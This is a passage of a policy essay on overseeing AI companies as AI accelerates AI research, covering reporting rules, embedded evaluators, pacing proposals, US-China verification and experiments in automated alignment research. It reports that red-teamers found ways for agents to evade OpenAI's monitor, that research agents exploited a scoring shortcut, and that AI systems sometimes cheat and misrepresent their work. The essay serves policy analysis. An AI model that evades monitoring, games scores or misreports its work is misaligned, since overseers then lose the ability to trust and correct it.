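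The United States has no comparable federal law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). If a company used a model internally for four months before releasing it, officials would not be able to examine it for at least the first three.

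A bill introduced in Congress in September 2025 would let officials demand code, training data and the model itself. But Kwon and Casper note that officials would have to know whom to ask, and that the bill's ban on releasing models that break its rules would not affect a company that did not release its model.

| Rules | What officials learn before a release | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
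| California | Quarterly risk summaries; serious incidents within 15 days | Whether the summaries are accurate, or which companies the law covers |
| New York | Quarterly risk summaries; serious incidents within 72 hours; a register of companies | Whether the summaries are accurate, or which internal models exist |
| European Union | Safety procedures; serious incidents | Test results for internal models, unless internal use counts as release |
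| US federal framework | What companies volunteer, up to 30 days ahead | Almost anything that happened earlier |

None of these rules clearly requires a company to report how much of its research AI does or how fast its models are improving. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either cover internal research inadequately or don't specify which indicators to report, citing Kwon and Casper as well as Matteo Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (June 2026). A company could comply fully with the law without reporting a dramatic acceleration in its research, as long as nothing went wrong.

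### From standard reports to resident inspectors

The least intrusive remedy is a standard report. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, how they decide to expand a model's internal use, and what incidents have occurred. Some companies already publish similar figures, but each chooses which ones. Standard definitions would let officials compare companies and follow trends, which they can't do when each company summarizes its risks in its own terms.

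Some figures would be too sensitive to publish. GovAI's list of metrics includes several of these, such as how a company divides its computing power. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think governments could collect them confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals protect secrets but can hide the change a government is looking for. If one of three equally large companies doubled its pace and the other two didn't change, the combined figure would rise by only a third.

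Cunningham and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their research budgets among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that do research. Standard indicators could show that progress had sped up, but this breakdown would help show whether it could keep speeding up.

For example, Cotra's estimate of the uplift at Anthropic assumed that labour and experiments matter equally. In a simple model where a company spends efficiently, the weight of each in the formula equals its share of spending. If people and AI researchers together took only 30% of the budget, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress would require an uplift of about 10 (2 to the power 1/0.3), compared with 4 under Cotra's assumption. A shortage of chips would make spending a less reliable guide, but even rough spending figures would be better than a guess.

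Reports still depend on the company's honesty and judgement. Outside auditors could check the figures against internal records and test models before staff use them widely. They can also find faults in an argument, as METR (2026) did in May when it judged Anthropic's case for low risk inadequate.

In a larger trial earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement. METR also reviewed non-public evidence on whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside a company. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR published. So competing companies will open their internal models to the same outsider, at least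 when they have that control over publication.

An auditor who only reads documents sees mostly what the company thought to write down. Evaluators embedded in the company can also ask follow-up questions, interview staff and watch how the rules work in practice. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes one such evaluation, in which two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it and learned that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models.

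However, embedded evaluators depend on the company's permission. During METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company withdrew one planned check and later removed much of the evidence from the published report. METR had secured the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least knew that something was missing. A company can also refuse access entirely. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

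Resident inspectors would have a legal right to be inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at American nuclear plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Nuclear inspectors have real-time access to monitoring data. An inspector at an AI company could likewise see staff give a model new permissions, or see its share of the work rise, in time to respond. METR's visit produced a good estimate of the pace, but by then the acceleration had been going on for about a year.

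The comparison with nuclear power is imperfect because nobody has agreed on equivalent standards for automated AI research. A nuclear inspector knows what a safe reading looks like, and a bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, but the first AI inspectors would spend much of their time working out what to measure. That is a reason to start with a few inspectors who have broad access and little power to issue orders, and to add powers once they know what normal research looks like.

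### Secret evidence and public verdicts

Anthropic's dispute with the British Parliament shows what companies want to protect. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked for METR's full report. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), saying that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a good reason not to publish something does not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee.

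Even people who want AI to slow down have some reason to accept the company's argument. If the redacted pages explain how Anthropic made its research faster, publishing them could help companies that take fewer precautions speed up too. But the argument also suits a company that wants to protect its trade secrets, because it can say that publishing them would endanger the public.

Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. Anthropic's public report in August left out the company's private view that AI might already have doubled the pace of its research. Disclosing that view would have been of little technical use to rivals, although it might have encouraged them to automate more. Redacting methods is easier to defend than redacting how fast a company thinks it is moving or how sure it is.

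Cotra (2026) argues more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. She thinks the field lacks such evidence, and that it is too early to concentrate on verifying companies' safety claims because most are too vague to prove or disprove.

Cotra thinks this would help in three ways. Companies could learn from one another's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, could help decide how to balance safety against speed. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. Her example is METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which left out the prompts and code the investigators used. She thinks a careful reader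 can still interpret the evidence about as well as she can.

Bank examiners keep their findings confidential, and the system works tolerably well, but they apply rules that already exist. If AI researchers still have to discover what safe practice is, secrecy does more harm, because few people can notice a mistake in the reasoning.

Companies could give outsiders more than a summary without publishing everything. METR has proposed that developers share more about how they train models and what their internal models can do, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. The most sensitive details would go only to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR concedes that companies might avoid looking for risks they would have to disclose. Requiring companies to run specific tests would reduce that temptation.

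Legislators could also see the evidence in confidence, as Byrne has asked to. If a company refused, the US Congress could issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents. Few legislators are qualified to judge an estimate of algorithmic progress, so they would need technical staff with permission to read it. They would mainly help by deciding whether the company had redacted only what it needed to. The public would still have to trust a conclusion it couldn't check, but it would not have to rely solely on an evaluator that depends on the company for access.

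Two changes would improve the present arrangement without exposing much. An independent referee, rather than the company, could decide which redactions to allow. Redactions could also expire after, say, a year, since details of a training method lose much of their commercial value when progress is this fast.

### Cost, capture and misuse

Inspection need not be expensive. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work. At that staffing level, two and a half people per company, ten people could watch four companies all year. The cost would matter more to small developers, but Chan and colleagues would reserve the strictest rules for companies whose AI is at or near the frontier of research ability. The bigger constraint is the shortage of people who understand the research well enough to inspect it, most of whom could earn far more at the companies.

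That shortage also makes capture likely, meaning that inspectors come to serve the industry they are supposed to watch. Salvaggio says that METR has close ties to that industry and that Anthropic commissioned its report. METR took no payment for the work, but it lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access and free use of their models. An evaluator that depends on companies for access has a reason to avoid offending them, even if they don't pay it.

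Government bodies can have the same problem. Matt Clifford took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic.

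A legal right of access would help, because an inspector could then publish a harsh finding without losing access. Governments could also pay inspectors from a levy on the whole industry, move them between companies and make them wait before taking jobs at those companies. These measures would not guarantee that anyone acts on what inspectors find. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had identified some of its weaknesses but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.

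The most serious objection is that the information governments collect could be misused. Foreign spies would try to steal detailed reports on every leading company, and officials could pass one company's methods to another or use the information to punish a company they disliked.

This worry became harder to dismiss in June 2026, when, according to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. The Washington Post reported that members of Congress from both parties asked what analysis officials had done beforehand and whether Anthropic's system differed from its competitors'. Better information might have made the decision fairer by letting officials compare the companies, but it might equally have given them a better pretext for it.

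Legislators can reduce the danger by limiting what officials may do with the data, making unauthorised disclosure a crime and keeping the inspectors separate from the agencies that award contracts or impose export controls. They can also require officials to give written reasons for any action based on the data. The American framework lacks even basic openness. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose how it tests models, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats companies alike.

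## Slowing the pace once the transition is under way

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, short of a full stop. Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. Governments that think the transition has begun have to decide whether to ban development that would cause such a jump in speed, and whether they could enforce the ban.

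### The argument for pacing

The argument has five premises:

1. AI progress could plausibly speed up sharply within the next few years.
2. Safety research, laws and institutions would not speed up as much.
3. People would use the extra time well.
4. Governments can enforce limits without handing the lead to less careful developers.
5. The benefits lost through delay are smaller than the harm avoided.

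If all five are true, governments should limit the pace once a sharp acceleration starts, and prepare to do so beforehand.

Some researchers reject the first premise. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Anthropic's warnings gave no real cause for concern, and that progress might or might not speed up. IFP, an American think tank, notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. METR's later estimate is strong evidence of a speed-up, at least at Anthropic. But the premise requires only that acceleration be plausible, because a government can design a limit that has little effect unless progress becomes very fast.

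AI could also speed up safety research, which would undermine the second premise. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement on an open problem in AI safety, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time achieved 23%. This is a serious objection, but many safety problems lack the clear score that this one had. Nobody knows how to score whether a model will stay honest once it is much more capable than the people checking it. People also need to be able to trust any AI that does safety research, and whether they can is part of what the research is meant to establish. Faster AI also does little to help parliaments agree on laws.

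Amodei himself once doubted the third premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

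Anthropic's delay of its next model gives a little evidence about how a company uses such time. The company postponed the model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped it move staff to security and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. So the company found useful work to do, but security faults are much easier to find and count than flaws in a model's aims.

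Mowshowitz (2026) thinks in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even Anthropic's idea of best practice is "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If so, a few more months of the same work would achieve little, which is a better argument for a longer delay or a different kind of research than for continuing at full speed.

The fifth premise requires comparing lost benefits with avoided risk. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so delay could lead to many deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-year delay leads to 20 million deaths that earlier cures would have prevented, and that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The delay then saves lives on average if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than a quarter of a percentage point (20 million divided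 by 8 billion).

That is a low bar for anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously, but someone who thinks the whole risk is smaller than a quarter of a percentage point has no reason to accept the delay. If the delay let a careless developer take the lead, it could result in the 20 million deaths and also raise the risk of extinction.

IFP argues that a slowdown could sacrifice far fewer benefits than critics fear. Companies could use the chips and staff they took off automated research to bring existing AI to more people, or to build specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. IFP adds that AI might still improve much faster than it does today. The argument is good for benefits that existing models can provide, but weaker for cures that depend on better models.

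Much of the disagreement is about whether a delay would reduce the risk, which depends on what governments limit and whether they can enforce those limits.

### What people have proposed

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, because they thought the world might need more time and currently has no way to get it. They did not ask anyone to slow down, so people who disagree about whether to slow AI could all sign, which helps to explain why so many did.

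Amodei went further in September and called for companies to slow down. In the first of three steps, every leading company would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees have. In the second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for the others.

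Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, and could block both releases and internal training.
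- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Once a model reached certain capability thresholds, companies could not train or deploy it unless safety and security had kept up.

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14. During that time, its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. Amodei calls this and the company's other voluntary steps experiments, and says the wait may get longer. The shorter wait is understandable, because a company that waits alone gives up more than one whose rivals have to wait too, but it means Anthropic is testing less than a quarter of the wait it wants the law to require.

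Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but according to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano fears that AI systems could take control from people within a year. If so, a wait of 60 or even 90 days is far too short.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Critics object that the list of traits could cover systems people already use.

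In November Casar made a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. Its scope would depend on how recursive self-improvement is defined. A definition that covered all use of AI to build better AI would force programmers at AI companies to give up the coding tools they use every day. One limited to AI that works with no human help would not cover the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, where people still direct the research.

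The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed proposals for the United States. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options:

1. A temporary pause. For example, companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable.
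3. A lag, under which companies could use AI in their research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
4. A maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company.

The group considers the fourth option the best in principle, because it would reward companies for making AI safer as well as for slowing down. Its example is a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month. Three companies at that limit would together run a risk of about 40% over 17 months. The group admits that this is enormous, and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It chose the 1% limit because, in the same example, an unrestricted race has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover.

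California may act before Congress does. In December, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from April 2027 the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers use for frontier AI research, and make them wait before using new models to help with that research. The bill does not yet specify the cap or the length of the wait. Lifland and his colleagues strongly support the bill and have advised one of its sponsoring organisations. They think, "quite optimistically", that it might provide about a year of extra time.

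The most ambitious plan is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends what the group calls Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than 2030. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, even with this delay the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

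Chan and colleagues list options for governments without choosing among them. Governments could require safety measures, such as monitoring of automated research, before a company expands that research. They could limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period. They could also arrange with data centres to pause particular research jobs in an emergency, and require companies to run the riskiest systems on networks cut off from the internet.

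| Proposal | Could companies keep making stronger models? | Where it stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement | Yes, it asks only for the means to slow down | OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed it |
| Amodei's legislation | Yes, with a wait, unless testers block a model | An outline, with some voluntary steps by Anthropic |
| SB 27 | Yes, with less computing power and older AI assistants | Newly introduced in California |
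| Sanders and Casar's bill | No | Not law, though Sanders urged a ban again in early December |
| Christiano's pause | Not until alignment and security are much better | A public call |
| Plan A | Yes, but slowly and under an international agreement | A published scenario |

### What a fixed wait would do

Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 180 days, and the law makes it wait 90 days before it uses each generation to develop the next. If all research stops during the wait, a generation takes 270 days, so the company produces new generations a third less often. If a generation takes only 60 days, the wait lengthens it to 150 days and reduces the rate by 60%. In general,

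reduction in rate = w / (T + w)

where T is the time a generation takes without the rule and w is the length of the wait.

The same wait has more effect the faster a company is moving, so the rule suits people who disagree about how fast AI will develop. Someone who expects generations to keep taking many months can accept it because they expect only a modest delay, while someone who expects an intelligence explosion gets a limit that becomes stronger as the explosion develops. With a 90-day wait and no research in the meantime, a company could produce at most about four generations a year, however good its AI became.

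In practice, people and the previous model would continue the research during the wait. Suppose research goes half as fast without the new model. In a 90-day wait, the company makes as much progress as it would in 45 days with the new model, so a 180-day generation takes 225 days, rather than the 270 it would take if research stopped during the wait.

| Time per generation | Wait | Reduction if research stops | Reduction if research continues at half speed |
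|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 90 days | 33% | 20% |
| 60 days | 90 days | 60% | 43% |
| 180 days | 14 days | 7% | 4% |
| 60 days | 14 days | 19% | 10% |

The effect is even smaller if the old model is nearly as useful as the new one. The company could also exceed the limit of four generations a year. If a generation took only 30 days with the new model, the company could use the old one to build the new model's successor in 60 days, before the wait was over.

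Anthropic's 14 days would therefore slow its research only slightly. They may be mainly useful for giving staff time to look for faults in a model before it helps build its successor. The nine-month lag would slow research much more. If AI progress is running at twice its old pace, a nine-month-old model is behind the newest one by what used to be 18 months of progress. The AI Futures Project adds that the lag would keep the newest models from sabotaging research, and that the public would probably get to use new models before the company's own researchers did.

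However, a lag or a compute cap slows a company at every stage, including early on, when the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is worth least. The project would rather save most of the delay for later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research.

### Checking what companies do

Companies are unlikely to slow down for long unless they can tell that their rivals are doing the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, yet all of them may prefer everyone to slow down.

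AI companies can't easily coordinate a slowdown by themselves. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. This is probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. A law that applied to every leading company would avoid the problem within one country.

Each rule requires an inspector to check different things. To enforce a cap on research computing power, the inspector needs records of what the company's chips were doing. To enforce a wait before a new model is used for research on making AI more capable, the inspector also needs to see who used the model and decide whether each task counted as such research. A limit on risk is the hardest to enforce because the inspector has to forecast what could go wrong.

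The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could impose some limits today with almost no preparation. Whistleblowers and harsh penalties might be enough to enforce a compute cap at first, though auditors inside the companies would be better. Evaluators like those who already work at Anthropic could similarly check that companies are observing a waiting period, but every leading company would need them.

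Companies could still get around the rules. A company that had to spend 70% of its computing power on customers could get a friendly customer to generate training data and sell it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying data generated by outside AI systems and from training on their customers' data. Companies could also pass off capabilities work as required safety research, because regulators would struggle to tell the two apart. The group would therefore make companies publish the results of that research and most of the code, so a company that used its safety allowance to improve its models would be paying for work that also benefited its competitors.

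SB 27 has a larger gap, because its limits would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Lifland and his colleagues warn that better algorithms may already allow a new model below that threshold to outperform the older, larger ones that the law would permit. A company could then automate its research with small new models and hardly slow down. Startups could also do research with a large company's newest model and pass on what they learned. The bill also requires no independent check of companies' figures on computing power until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, so until then it would mostly restrain the companies that reported honestly.

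### Competition with China

The most common objection to a slowdown in the United States is that China would catch up. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If the lead is nine months and Chinese developers continue at the Americans' previous pace, slowing American progress by a third would eliminate the lead in 27 months, and a complete pause would eliminate it in nine.

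Given those numbers, a short wait looks better than a long pause by one country. The United States could adopt the wait now and drop it if China came too close, but with a pause it would soon have to get China's agreement or accept falling behind. This conclusion would change if Christiano's estimate of the danger is right, because a lead is worth little to a country that cannot control the AI it builds.

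The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of better American models, a practice called distillation, and they may steal American algorithms. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy. This argument is probably right while China is behind, but the effect would shrink as the gap closed.

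Amodei wants to protect America's lead with tighter controls on exports of AI chips to China. Anthropic argues in a paper on US-China competition that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, largely thanks to American technology, and should not squander it. Export controls could make a slowdown safer for the United States, but they make an agreement harder to reach, since China has little reason to sign a deal that keeps it behind.

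Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* nonetheless calls such a deal, a joint regulatory regime with China, the plan's linchpin. Each country would need to know roughly how many advanced chips the other had, where they were and what they were being used for. It would also need to be confident that the other had no large secret data centre. Sales records, satellite images and electricity use can help locate big facilities. It is much harder to find out what the chips inside are computing without also learning military or commercial secrets.

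*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt until people can build superintelligence safely. It acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information. It also concedes that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and America's technological lead, but argues that a race would be more dangerous.

Verification gets harder over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a secret project would need only a ninth of the chips to train the same model. An agreement would therefore need to lower its limits every year or restrict research into better algorithms, and inspectors can't observe that research by satellite.

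IFP wants government and industry to start building the tools now, with hardware test sites, prizes for inventors and one data centre designed so that outsiders can verify everything it does. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without the other side's cooperation. Much of this equipment is still being researched or prototyped, so the two governments could not yet reliably verify a deal as demanding as Plan A.

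The United States and China could take smaller steps sooner. Amodei welcomes the White House's moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. IFP suggests that the two governments use their existing talks to write joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share early warnings, rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games and make clear how they would respond if a rival rapidly expanded its automated research. These measures could make a later limit on the pace easier to agree on and lower the chance that one country attacks because it misreads the other's actions, though they would not limit the pace themselves.

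### Who controls the limits

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is that established companies want rules they can afford and smaller competitors can't. Testing and resident evaluators cost money, and a slowdown that affects everyone equally may preserve the leading company's advantage.

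In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is also suspicious of Amodei's position, because Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. But Karpf thinks the race among companies is dangerous, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Unlike Sacks's objection, which is a reason to distrust the limits themselves, Karpf's is a reason for elected governments to set them.

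Parts of Amodei's plan are hard to explain as an attempt at regulatory capture. He would exempt companies far from the frontier and let individual states pass stricter laws. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, he also says that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for a single lenient national law and immunity from lawsuits. Even so, the details matter, because a licence to test AI models, for example, could be very valuable to a company's friends.

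The Trump administration has sent mixed signals. The Associated Press reported in September that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November, according to Reuters, he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Yet Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The administration seems willing to encourage voluntary measures but has shown little sign that it would support a legal speed limit.

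In June, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models without a new law, citing undefined national security concerns, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Officials can therefore already hold back one company on grounds that outsiders cannot examine. With a formal power to slow AI research, they could do this more easily, and could spare a company they favoured.

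Some limits are easier for officials to abuse than others. As the AI Futures Project points out, a cap on computing power would apply equally to every leading company, but a limit based on estimated risk, which the group thinks would target the danger best, could let a hostile government single out one company. As long as the administration refuses to explain how it tests models, a fixed number of days or a fixed share of computing power is safer, though cruder. Congress could further reduce the risk of abuse by writing the number into law, applying it to every company above a stated size, letting companies appeal to a court, and making the power expire unless renewed.

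## Directing AI research toward safety and preparing institutions

Slowing AI progress gives people more time, but it doesn't determine what companies work on. Governments can also try to change the direction of progress, so that safety methods and defences arrive before the dangers they protect against. People who oppose any slowdown can still support this.

### Why the order of inventions matters

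Differential technological development, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in 2002, means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The gap to watch is the time between when a danger arrives and when people have a defence against it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous technology would arrive in 10 years and the defence in 12.

| What changes | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years without a defence |
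|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 |
| Everything goes twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 6 | 1 |
| Everything goes half as fast | Year 20 | Year 24 | 4 |
| Only the danger comes twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 12 | 7 |
| Only the defence comes twice as fast | Year 10 | Year 6 | 0 |

Slowing everything down equally makes the gap longer, which is a fair argument against an indiscriminate slowdown. But AI is unlikely to speed everything up equally. It may speed up a threat, such as a virus, more than the physical work of defending against it, such as making a vaccine, so the fourth row is closer to what Chan and his co-authors fear. A government that can't change the overall pace may still be able to get the defence ready sooner.

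Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz make an economic case for steering in *Steering Technological Progress*, a March 2026 working paper that Chan and colleagues cite. Companies choose the inventions that earn them the most, regardless of the effect on other people's wages. If a government could compensate the losers at no cost, it could let companies maximise output and then share out the gains. In practice redistribution is costly, so it can be better to favour inventions that raise demand for workers, even if they add slightly less to output. Once technology has lowered the value of labour far enough, however, steering does less good and governments should rely more on redistribution.

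Korinek and Stiglitz focus on incomes, but similar reasoning applies to safety. A company that makes its models safer bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit, so it will probably do too little. The case for steering is arguably stronger for safety than for wages, because nobody can compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe.

### An experiment in automated safety research

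If AI takes over AI research, it could take over safety research too. The best-known test of this is the experiment IFP cites, which Anthropic published in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a small version of a central problem in alignment: how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model stood in for the people, and a stronger model stood in for the more capable AI.

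The weak model labels examples, such as which of two chatbot answers is better, and gets some of the labels wrong. The strong model then learns from those flawed labels. A good training method gets the strong model to perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The score is

share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model, "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If teacher is 60% and ceiling is 80%, a student accuracy of 70% recovers half the gap.

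Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. They had far more working hours than two people have in a week, and they could submit unlimited attempts and see the score each time. They were also free to invent new methods, while the people were tuning known ones. People also made some of the important choices. They picked the problem and the scoring rule, and the agents improved faster when each was assigned a different research direction at the start. Without those assignments, they soon settled on a few similar ideas.

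It is less clear how useful the discoveries are. Wen and his co-authors tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming. The best one worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They also adapted one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's real training system, where it improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they had not found the right way to draw out what the larger model knew, and they had tried only one simple approach. Still, the agents' methods tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

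A follow-up in August was closer to ordinary safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the behaviour substantially while mostly preserving the models' general ability. They also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and did better than ideas from experienced researchers. But Anthropic cautions that such tests are only proxies for real-world behaviour. It also did not check whether the improvements survive prolonged further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model might well go through.

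### Work with a clear score

Both experiments used problems that a computer can score, so an agent can try an idea, see the result within hours and try again with no person involved. If an expert had to spend two hours judging each idea instead, 1,000 ideas would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

Much safety research has no such score, including work on whether a far more capable model would stay honest. Research on making AI more capable has many usable scores, such as how fast a program runs or how much computing power training takes. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Anthropic reports that its best model made the code about three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

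Automation may therefore speed up capabilities research more than safety research, leaving safety further behind even though both go faster. Suppose half of safety research and 80% of capabilities research have clear scores, and AI can do those parts instantly. Safety research would then go at most twice as fast, and capabilities research at most five times as fast.

Wen and colleagues are more optimistic. They think automating the well-specified problems would free researchers for vaguer ones that need human judgement, and that a general solution to weak supervision would help AI work on problems without a score. The most valuable job for people would then be designing good tests. This division of work seems sensible, but the general solution does not exist yet, and a test of alignment is useful only if a high score means that a model is safer.

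In the April experiment, the agents found that the most common answer on the mathematics problems was often correct, so they could score well without solving the problem they had been set. The researchers noticed this and used the mathematics and programming tasks only to check ideas developed elsewhere. In a much larger research programme, people might miss shortcuts like this.

A more serious worry is that an AI system with bad aims could produce safety research that looks sound but isn't. Chan and colleagues note that today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. When an attempt to make a model more capable fails, people usually notice quickly because the model doesn't improve, but a failed attempt to make it safe may go unnoticed until the model is in a situation that nobody tested.

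This is a good reason not to hand safety research over to AI entirely, but a weaker reason not to use AI for it. Checking an idea is often easier than finding it, and most of the ideas in the April experiment were simple enough for the researchers to understand. The ideas also did not keep getting more complicated as the scores rose. But the researchers called a few of them "alien", and if such ideas become common, people will have to spend much longer checking them or accept methods they don't understand.

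### How much of the work goes to safety

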